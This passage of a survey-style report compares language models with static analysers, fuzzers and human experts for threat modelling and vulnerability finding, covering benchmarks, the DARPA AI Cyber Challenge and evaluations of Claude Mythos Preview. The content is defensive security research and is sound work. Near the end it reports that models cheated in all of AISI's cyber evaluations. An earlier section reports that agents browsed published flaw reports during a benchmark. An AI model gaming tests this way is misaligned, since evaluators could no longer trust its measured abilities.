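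The panel rejected most of ThreatForest's matches between steps and catalogue entries. The benchmark matches threats to each other, which is a different task, so its error rate could be much lower.

Another option is to ask a language model whether two threats are the same. The Aalborg University master's thesis that found invented assets in some tools' output used this method. It also had a person mark a made-up threat model to check the language model judges. A language model can consider the description of the system, unlike a simple comparison of two sentences, but it may accept a plausible threat for the same reason that another language model wrote it.

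| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Can recognise a threat in unfamiliar words and use knowledge of the system | Slow, and depends on how generous the expert is | Adamov and colleagues |
| Comparing framework labels | Easy to repeat | Rewards the right category even if the threat is vague | Munshi and colleagues |
| Comparing meanings with a sentence transformer | Fast, and gives the same result each time | Can confuse related threats | Mollaeefar and colleagues |
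| Language model as judge | Can consider the context | May share the mistakes of the model it is marking | The Aalborg thesis |

Automatic matching made the study by Mollaeefar and colleagues practical. If each of the 56 threat models had 20 entries, checking every entry against a single baseline of 20 threats would take 22,400 comparisons. Few experts would agree to do that by hand, and those who did would probably become less consistent as they went on.

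Matching errors may have lowered the tools' scores in that benchmark. They are a weaker explanation for the tools' poor results on expert-level threats, because the same software also compared the tools' results with the novices'. But experts may write longer or more technical descriptions that are harder to match, so the method could still account for some of the gap.

### How both results can be true

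Suppose an expert lists 20 threats to the online shop. Twelve are common to most shops, such as password guessing and cross-site scripting. The other eight are specific to how this shop works, such as an employee issuing refunds to a friend. A rule-based tool finds seven of the common threats and none of the specific ones. A language model finds 11 of the common threats and one of the specific ones.

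- On the common threats, the language model wins by 11 to 7 (92% against 58%).
- On the whole list, it wins by 12 to 7 (60% against 35%).
- On the threats specific to this shop, it finds 1 of 8 (12.5%).

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the answer lists is real. People build deliberately vulnerable applications to teach well-known flaws, so a list of those flaws mostly contains ones that a good textbook covers. This suits a language model, which has been trained on such textbooks. An expert who studies a biometric system also lists threats that no textbook connects with it.

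The studies also used different baselines. Adamov and colleagues compared ThreMoLIA with a program that did not cover 44% of the bank's known vulnerabilities. That program is easier to outperform than a human specialist, so a tool could do much better than the program and still fall well short of the specialist.

Differences in scoring probably widened the gap between the two studies. An expert could credit ThreMoLIA for describing a condition that makes a vulnerability possible, even if the wording was different, but software that compares sentences may not match the two. The benchmark also tested several models available by 2025, while every ThreMoLIA result came from GPT-5, so some of the gap may come from GPT-5 being newer and more capable. Only testing the same model on both sets of systems could separate these causes.

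### Tools that combine rules and language models

Comparing language models with specialist tools is becoming harder because many products now contain both. The Aalborg thesis reviewed six products that advertise AI features, including IriusRisk, ThreatModeler and STRIDE GPT. Many still relied on rules to find threats, rate risks and suggest fixes, and used AI mainly to draw the system. A good result for such a product could therefore come from its rule library rather than its language model.

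The thesis then tested IriusRisk, ThreatCanvas and STRIDE GPT on three systems: a web application, a message queue (software that passes messages between programs) and a set of internet-connected devices. It compared their output with human-made threat models. The tools found some of the same threats, and their threat models were broadly comparable with the human ones, apart from the invented assets. This result is more favourable than the one from the biometric benchmark, but the systems were probably more familiar, and broad similarity to an example is an easier standard than finding the threats that experts find.

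The closest test for privacy threats compares groups of language models with single ones. Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) tested a tool in which several agents imitate a group working through LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart of STRIDE (*Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*). Privacy and security can conflict. A record that proves who placed each order protects the shop against repudiation, but LINDDUN treats such proof as a possible threat to the customer.

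Bissoli and colleagues found that groups of agents could produce more accurate and complete lists than a single agent, and that models running on the researchers' own computers could do about as well as cloud models. In ThreatForest, however, dividing the work between agents mostly lowered the ratings, possibly because its agents built their attack trees separately, whereas agents in a discussion can respond to each other. A group of language models is still a poor substitute for a meeting when the missing information is known only to someone who wasn't consulted.

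Other comparisons leave out specialist tools. For example, Francisco, Arima and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Manus against one another on a real company-style backend system. Such a test can help a team choose between chatbots, but it can't show whether any of them finds more threats than Microsoft's free tool.

### The missing tests of 2026 models

No published study seems to have compared a frontier model from late 2026 with both a rule-based tool and human experts on the same design. The strongest direct comparison used GPT-5, released in August 2025. The closest thing to an expert's assessment of a newer model is the Shostack + Friends Blog post that criticised one answer from Claude Opus 4.7, but it didn't count the threats the answer missed.

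Newer models will probably do better on expert-level threats, since reasoning ability explained a good part of the difference between tools in the biometric benchmark. These studies give little basis for predicting how much better. The STRIDE scores in the cloud test are already near the maximum, so they would show little further progress. Some expert threats also depend on facts that the model never receives. If the diagram doesn't show that employees can issue refunds, a more capable model may be better at asking about refunds, but someone would still have to provide the answer.

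Munshi and colleagues spent about $500 running their whole experiment with six models, while preparing the systems and answers took thousands of hours of expert work. They published the dataset, so anyone can now test a new model on it cheaply. However, the new model may already have been trained on the published answers. A fresh test would need experts to analyse systems that they keep private.

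## Finding flaws in code: language models and static analysers

Once the builders of the online shop have written its code, they can search it for vulnerabilities. At this stage, the alternatives to a language model are static analysers, which examine code without running it, and fuzzers, which run it. In the largest recent comparison, general-purpose models working as agents found four to five times as many known flaws as the best-known free analyser. False alarms remain a problem for most tools, and some of the best results come from combining models with older tools.

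### How static analysers and fuzzers work

Suppose the shop has a search box, and its code inserts whatever the customer types straight into a database query. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets a customer type part of a query instead of a product name and have the database run it.

CodeQL, an analyser from GitHub, turns the code into a database of facts, such as which function calls which and where each value goes. A security rule is a query on that database. The rule for SQL injection lists sources, where outside data enters (the search box), and sinks, where it could do harm (the command that runs a database query). CodeQL reports a flaw if it can trace data from a source to a sink along a path that doesn't pass through a sanitiser, which is code that makes the data safe. Semgrep, another widely used analyser, is faster but usually cruder because it mainly compares the structure of the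 code with patterns, such as a query assembled from pieces of text.

CodeQL and Semgrep both depend on somebody having listed the functions that matter, and both take shortcuts when tracking data. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a short program that stores a visitor's text and a fixed, harmless text in the same table under different names. The program then fetches the harmless text and uses it in a system command. Both tools report a flaw because outside data went into the table and the command uses a value from it. Neither tracks which entry the program fetched, although a person reading the code can see that the command is safe.

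A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly, usually making small changes to earlier inputs and keeping the ones that reach new parts of the code. If the program crashes or misuses memory, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. Anyone can run that input again, so the problem is hard to dispute. But someone first has to write a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test. Fuzzers also get stuck on strict formats, because most random changes to a PDF, for example, produce a file that the program rejects immediately.

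Neither kind of tool helps much with the missing ownership check on the shop's order page. The page doesn't crash, and fetching an order by its number isn't dangerous in itself. A language model might notice the missing check because the names and comments in the code suggest that each order belongs to a customer. It doesn't need a rule for this, but it may report different flaws each time it runs and may not have read all the code.

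### A test on 265 known flaws

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools on whole projects instead of short extracts. Four were the traditional analysers CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs (for Java) and Clang Static Analyzer (for C and C++). Five were specialised detectors that use a language model inside a fixed procedure. IRIS, for example, asks a model which of a project's functions are sources and sinks, puts the answers into CodeQL queries, and asks a model to check the results. The other two were general coding agents, Codex (using GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6), which could search files and run commands but not use the internet.

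The researchers collected 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. Each tool searched only for the types it supports. Adding up the published results for each type gives these totals, with GPT-5.4 as the model in all five specialised detectors:

| Tool | Kind | Known flaws found | Share found | Share of warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General agent | 192 of 265 | 72% | 31% |
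| Codex | General agent | 165 of 265 | 62% | 46% |
| INFERROI | Specialised detector | 33 of 50 | 66% | 20% |
| IRIS | Specialised detector | 33 of 105 | 31% | 7% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised detector | 1 of 39 | 3% | 20% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised detector | 2 of 110 | 2% | 3% |
| KNighter | Specialised detector | 0 of 110 | 0% | No warnings |
| SpotBugs | Traditional | 23 of 155 | 15% | 2% |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 37 of 265 | 14% | 3% |
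| Semgrep | Traditional | 7 of 215 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 0 of 110 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is a harsh measure of precision because a warning in an affected file counts as wrong unless it matches the known flaw, even if it describes a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

The traditional tools found few flaws that the model-based tools missed. The specialised detectors did surprisingly badly, apart from INFERROI, which looks for only one type of flaw (files and other resources that a program opens and never closes). RepoAudit and Codex both ran on GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit found 2 of the flaws in C and C++ while Codex found 66, so a weak model can't explain the poor results. RepoAudit uses the model mainly to describe paths through the code in a set format, and ordinary software then checks these descriptions for flaws. If a description is incomplete or the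 software can't read it, RepoAudit misses the flaw. Replacing a detector's original model with GPT-5.4 barely changed how many flaws it found, though it often reduced false alarms.

### Why the tools missed flaws

Most of the missed flaws in C and C++ had one of two causes. Either the tool didn't know which of the project's functions mattered, or it knew but never examined the place where the code used them. To test the first cause, Li and colleagues took the 50 memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. They gave four tools a complete list of the functions that each project uses to reserve and release memory:

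| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Codex | 34 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| RepoAudit | 0 of 50 | 24 of 50 |

CodeQL's low score therefore largely reflects its standard rules. A team that writes rules for its own code could expect much better results, although the agents found more leaks without the list than CodeQL did with it.

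The flaws the agents missed tended to be in longer files. In one case, neither agent's searches found the project's own function for reserving memory, probably because the file had more than 17,000 lines. File length largely didn't affect IRIS and INFERROI, because older analysis methods give them a compact map of the code to work from.

The known flaws were public, so the models may have seen descriptions or fixes of them in training. The researchers found no sign in the agents' logs that the agents had relied on such knowledge. They ran each model-based tool only once per setup, so small differences between tools mean little.

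### False alarms in live projects

The same researchers then ran the tools on 24 actively maintained projects and modules, including parts of Linux and the Jenkins build server. Nobody knows how many flaws these contain, so the researchers measured the share of warnings that were false. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, up to 300 per tool and project, 5,896 (92%) were false.

| Tool | Total warnings | False, C and C++ | False, Java |
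|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 131 | 74% | 82% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 268 | Not supported | 79% |
| CodeQL | 6,874 | 86% | 77% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 86% | Not supported |
| SpotBugs | 1,008 | Not supported | 86% |
| Semgrep | 369 | 100% | 93% |

For the other specialised detectors, at least 95% of the warnings were false.

Codex has by far the best figures, but it also labelled which warnings were false. People rechecked 621 of its labels and agreed with 94%. They checked up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project, so they probably saw nearly all of the 44 warnings Codex itself reported. This makes it less of a problem that Codex labelled its own warnings.

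A low rate of false alarms also doesn't mean that a tool finds more. On gpac, a multimedia project, CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers (references to nothing, which crash a program when it uses them). About 76% of a sample were false, mostly because the functions never return a null pointer under the project's conventions. If the sample was representative, about 1,500 of the warnings were real, while Codex reported only four problems in the same project, all real. However, few people would read all 6,345 warnings to find the real ones.

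Li and colleagues traced 63% of the false alarms to a tool misjudging what a piece of code does. IRIS, for instance, treated storing an item in a table, an ordinary operation, as a dangerous sink. Another 15% occurred because the tool didn't follow the code far enough. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux function that returns without releasing memory, but the function that calls it releases that memory. In 9% of cases, the tool missed a safeguard.

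IRIS with its original GPT-4 model produced nearly a third of all the false alarms, so it heavily influences these overall percentages. CodeQL's most common fault was not following the code far enough (36%). Models also make some mistakes of their own. The text editor Vim has two versions of one function for different operating systems, and no copy of the program contains both. One model treated the first call as using one version and the second call as using the other, and reported a flaw that couldn't occur.

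The agents were also cheaper than many of the specialised detectors. On average, Codex cost about $5 and took 15 minutes per project, while Claude Code cost about $10 and took 13 minutes. RepoAudit with its original model averaged $173 and once cost $1,248. CodeQL and Semgrep had no model costs, and CodeQL took 21 minutes on average while Semgrep took less than one.

### Four WordPress plugins

A smaller test gave similar results for websites. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. Each plugin had one known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Each model analysed every plugin three times with each of five prompts, for a total of 60 runs per model.

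Claude Opus 4.6 did best, reporting the known flaw in 63% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the downloadable MiniMax M2.5 reported it in 47–48%, and two Qwen models did so in 35–37%. No model found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, an image plugin, in a combined 90 attempts. Claude therefore reported the flaw in 38 of its 45 runs on the other three plugins, or 84%.

The flaw that they all missed arises because the plugin sanitises a visitor's text correctly, then edits the result in a way that makes it dangerous again. According to their logs, the models that examined this code treated the text as safe because it had been sanitised, as a simple analyser rule would. The flaw can also be exploited only if the site's owner has switched on an option that is off by default, which may have led models to skip that code.

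Semgrep's free edition reported 19 problems in the four plugins but none of the known flaws. The researchers used only three freely available rule sets, and they note that custom or more advanced ones might do better. They didn't test CodeQL. Because there were only four known flaws, a single extra rule could have raised Semgrep's score from 0% to 25%.

Two of the five prompts also helped the models by naming the type of flaw to look for, and those prompts generally worked better. A team can do the same by asking about one type of flaw at a time, but it then has more reports to read. Together the models reported over 1,600 problems, and one Claude report listed 48. Neef and colleagues checked only whether the known flaw was among them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

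Repeated runs often gave different results. Gemini got the same result in all three runs for 95% of the combinations of prompt and plugin, Claude for 75% and the Qwen models for 50%. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

### Checking the analysers against people

Researchers often use CodeQL or Semgrep to judge whether code written by a language model is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) tested how reliable those judgements are. Their reviewers examined 1,080 code samples that GPT-4o wrote for tasks that were each designed to invite a particular weakness. They found that weakness in 39% of the samples and labelled the other 61% secure.

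The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep labelled 60% secure, but these were often not the same samples. It agreed with the reviewers on 65% of the samples, and CodeQL agreed with them on 61%. Labelling every sample secure would also have given 61% agreement.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% |
| Samples that both flagged | 76% | 30% |

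The published figures are not quite consistent. With 39% of the samples vulnerable, CodeQL's precision and recall imply agreement of about 68%, and Semgrep's imply about 63%, but the published agreement figures rank Semgrep higher. This evidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two tools. On the published agreement figures, CodeQL did no better than labelling every sample secure, and Semgrep did only slightly better. On the recalculated figures, neither tool beat that baseline by more than about 7 percentage points.

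Both analysers found a larger share of flaws here than in the test by Li and colleagues, where CodeQL found 14% and Semgrep 3%. One likely reason is that these samples were short and built around well-known weaknesses of the sort that standard rules describe.

### Letting a model check the warnings

A team can combine an analyser and a language model by running the analyser with broad rules, giving the model each warning along with access to the code, and having people read only the warnings that the model classifies as real. This suits both tools, because the analyser covers all the code and the model can recognise a harmless case like the table with two entries. But if the model classifies a real flaw as harmless, nobody will look at it.

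Xiong and Zhang tested whether language models could reduce false alarms from static analysers. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one of four analysers raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the safe programs. SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6.3%. The same model without the agent, answering in a single response, reduced it to 23%.

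The agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. Combining these results gives a rough idea of what a team would gain and lose:

- Before filtering: about 2,700 warnings, roughly half of them false.
- After filtering: about 1,180 warnings, 7% of them false, with 314 real flaws gone.

The agent wrongly dismissed about 1% of the SQL injection flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws (scrambling data such as passwords with an outdated method). It could follow data through a program reliably, but it tended to treat outdated cryptography as poor practice rather than a flaw. A team could therefore let a model filter injection warnings but have a person review every cryptography warning.

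The OpenHands agent with GPT-5 caught 93% of the false alarms among CodeQL warnings from real Java projects, the highest share of any filter. That figure is misleading on its own because the same filter also dismissed 12 of the 18 real problems it judged. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 21 of 31 false alarms but dismissed 2 of 19 real problems, which most security teams would prefer.

Xiong and Zhang also used 50 warnings from C and C++ projects whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. SWE-agent identified 21 of the 22 false alarms but also dismissed one real problem. Claude without the agent identified 8, and still only 8 when given the files that the agent had opened, so the agent's advantage came from searching step by step and not just from having more code to read. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were about supposedly unused variables,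 which are rarely a security problem.

Agents don't help every model. DeepSeek Chat filtered warnings on the OWASP Benchmark slightly better without one. With SWE-agent, it often turned from the warning it was checking to other possible weaknesses, then labelled the original warning as real.

The other evidence comes from the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 warnings about the company's own code. Developers there had already established that 328 were false and 105 were real. Checking a warning takes them 10 to 20 minutes, over one or two rounds.

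Simply asking a model to separate false alarms from real bugs worked poorly. Claude Opus 4 removed 26% of the false alarms but also dismissed 17% of the real bugs. A method called LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of the false alarms and dismissed 12–25% of the real bugs, depending on the model. It uses static analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the flagged line, then has a model look up the relevant code and judge whether those conditions can all hold at once.

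Across all 433 warnings, Claude Opus 4 would remove about 308 false alarms but also discard about 13 real bugs. This would cost about $52 and save between 50 and 100 hours of checking. Du and colleagues say that companies expect to keep at least 90% of real bugs, which no version achieved. They suggest that the model could replace one of the two rounds of human review. Its explanations also cut the time the remaining reviewers spend on each warning from about ten minutes to three.

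The method did worst on long functions with many nested conditions. The study also covered only three kinds of bug (null pointers, reading outside a list's bounds and dividing by zero), so it didn't test whether the method can find missing permission checks like the shop's.

### Models, fuzzers and analysers in one contest

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build systems that find and fix flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, contrasts the real open-source software used in this contest with the simplified programs used in an earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016.

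*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, held in August 2025. Seven systems spent about 143 hours searching projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were based on past flaws but newly written so that no model could have seen them in training. A team could prove a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it, and earned more for a working fix.

Most of the systems combined models with older tools in roughly this way:

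1. A language model reads the harness and writes a short program that generates promising inputs.
2. Fuzzers make thousands of variations on those inputs.
3. If the fuzzers get stuck at a check in the code, a model writes an input to get past it.
4. Meanwhile, models and static analysers list suspicious places, and an agent tries to write an input that triggers each suspected flaw.
5. Failed attempts go to the fuzzers, because a near miss may need only a small change.

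In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws. Early reports on the final, such as Cybersecurity Dive's, gave the success rate as 77% because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and the cost per successful task at about $152.

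The final ranking doesn't show which technique works best. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. The second- and third-placed systems' performance dropped partway through, possibly because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

The points for proving flaws are more informative. Team Atlanta, which used nearly every available technique, got 79.6. 42-b3yond-6ug came second with 70.1, using fuzzing and program analysis, with language models only in supporting jobs such as writing the first inputs. It beat four teams with 48 to 54 points whose agents wrote inputs to trigger specific flaws. It came sixth overall, largely because a fault in its software lost it most of its points for fixes. Where a harness exists and running the program reveals the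 flaw, a good fuzzer can still compete with language models. But every team used a language model somewhere, so the results don't measure how well fuzzers would have done alone.

The organisers also sent the teams 13 static analyser warnings to judge, five of them false. Team Atlanta and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, confirmed a warning only if they had an input that triggered a flaw at the location it flagged, and otherwise gave no verdict. Unlike the filters that Xiong and Zhang tested, this approach never dismisses a real flaw.

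### How code benchmarks mislead

Older tests of language models mostly used large collections of single functions, each labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Their creators often labelled a function as vulnerable because a security fix had changed it. But programmers tend to tidy up other code in the same fix, so many labels were wrong. Near-identical functions could also appear in both the training and test data, so models could score well by remembering examples.

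In 2024, Ding, Fu and colleagues built PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions with more accurate labels, no duplicates, and test functions that were newer than the training functions. A 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul, an older collection, and 3% on PrimeVul. That model is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence of what models can do now, but the gap between them shows how much a faulty benchmark can inflate a score.

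PrimeVul still tested models on one function at a time. Suppose the shop has a function that takes an order number and returns the order. It is safe only if the calling code has already checked that the order belongs to the customer. The function alone doesn't show whether this check was made, so a model that answers correctly may have guessed or picked up on an irrelevant detail.

An uneven mix of examples also causes problems. At Tencent, Du and colleagues tested LineVul, an older model trained on the Big-Vul dataset, in which most functions are safe. LineVul labelled every warning false, so it was correct on the 76% that were false but missed all 105 real bugs.

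A different problem with newer models is that they may have read the answers. In early trials by Neef and colleagues, some agents went online and read published reports of the flaws they were supposed to find, so the researchers told the agents not to browse. Xiong and Zhang tested for memorised answers by giving models only the names of the OWASP Benchmark's programs and asking which were vulnerable. The models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, so they probably had not memorised the labels, though they could still have learned the style of the programs.

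No single benchmark has replaced PrimeVul. Recent studies give the model a whole project, use flaws that became public after its training, or require an input that triggers the flaw. This change is far from complete. Firouzi and Ghafari examined 24 studies on detecting or repairing vulnerabilities, published in leading software engineering journals and conferences in 2025, and found that seven used Big-Vul and three used PrimeVul.

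The newer tests have drawbacks too. Checking answers on whole projects takes so much work that Neef and colleagues tested only four plugins. Tests that use recent flaws go out of date, because the next model may have seen those flaws in training. Planted flaws avoid that problem, but they may be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers make by accident.

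## Finding unknown flaws in widely used software

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported, so looking for these flaws, called zero-days, in real software avoids one of the main problems with code benchmarks. However, as with threats to a real system, nobody can calculate recall. Companies usually publish a count of what they found but few details, because describing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers.

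### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it at first shared only with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say they had not trained the model specifically for security work, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

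The search was simple. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check whether suspected flaws were real, and reported any it found. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports. Nearly all the flaws came from runs in which nobody intervened after the first prompt. But people chose the projects and checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the people who maintain the software.

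In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that the test conditions and the human role were unclear. The description by Carlini and colleagues answers part of that complaint. Outsiders still couldn't check most of the findings, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports it was keeping secret, which can later prove that it had the reports in April, but not that the flaws are serious.

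Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's severity ratings on 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model on 89% of the reports and were within one level on 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, at this rate, the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. That estimate depends on the 198 reports being typical, and they may not be, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers.

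Carlini and colleagues describe mainly memory errors. A tool called AddressSanitizer reliably detects these when they happen, so a model can confirm a suspected error by running the program. Anthropic reported 112 bugs that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. False alarms would probably be more common for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as the online shop's missing ownership check.

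### Had older tools missed these flaws?

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. People have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that there are research papers on how to do it, yet according to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed this flaw. Fuzzers probably missed it because random changes almost never produce the unusual video that triggers it. The flaw isn't critical, though, and Carlini and colleagues expect it to be hard to exploit.

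The oldest flaw they mention was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug could have let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

Anthropic chose these examples because they were striking, and they don't show how many of the thousands of other flaws an older tool would have found with similar effort. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Nobody appears to have published what $20,000 of extra fuzzing, or of an expert's time writing CodeQL rules, would have found in the same code.

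### Better at exploiting, less clearly better at finding

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, and the evidence for a jump is much stronger for exploiting them than for finding them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributes earlier claims that the two models were equally good partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which did perform about as well as GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

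The best models already scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had disclosed. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Several of Anthropic's partners also praised the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks.

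Epoch AI warns that these partners received free use of the model and aren't neutral. It also notes that Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits. Organisations that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws, even with the same model.

Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at this. AISLE, a startup that sells AI security research, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, but AISLE had also found new ones. Its post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes an earlier result. In autumn 2025, OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced four flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers, three of which AISLE's system had found. OpenSSL's maintainers published these flaws, so the result doesn't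 depend only on AISLE's word.

Another security company, Forescout, tested 50 models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, every model completed basic vulnerability research tasks in 2026, whereas 55% of models had failed them a year earlier.

Anthropic's own comparison with Opus 4.6 helps to separate the model from the spending, because both models had the same number of runs on about a thousand open-source projects:

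| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, from about 7,000 runs | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete control of the program, from the same runs | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed | 2 | 181 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes, but wrote about 90 times as many working exploits. A run may have cost more with the newer model, so the comparison isn't quite at equal cost. Still, it suggests that the model improved much less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Results were similar in a later version of Anthropic's test, for which Epoch AI quotes crash rates of 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

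Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately. A model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves the people who read its reports a lot of time.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the review. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responds to similar criticism of his explainer video about the model. He puts the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50, a fairly large concession given that he was defending his own video.

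### What CyberGym measures

CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, measures how well a model can reproduce known flaws, not how well it finds unknown ones. It contains 1,507 past flaws in real software. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. The answer counts only if the same input doesn't crash the fixed version, which is meant to show that the model triggered the right flaw.

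In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic later updated the Opus 4.6 figure, and Epoch AI then used 74%. The update reduces the gap from 16.5 points to about 9, though neither model changed.

Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so a perfect model might score only 95%. The instructions also don't make clear that the model must trigger the described flaw. Anthropic found that frontier models could cause some crash in over 95% of the programs. A model that triggers a different, unfixed flaw gets no credit, even though someone searching for zero-days would value that result. Newer models have little room to improve on this test, and a few extra points would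 mean very little.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests, some of which require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

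GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's later scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The first two scores are too close to show which model is better.

AISI also built a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

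AISI tracks progress by estimating the longest task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. The newest estimates are very uncertain because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

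These tests don't show how many flaws a model would find in a browser. AISI's tasks all have a solution, so a model can rely on there being something to find, whereas most files in a real project contain nothing of interest. AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may include some tasks that a model passed without using the skill being tested.

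### What curl's maintainers received

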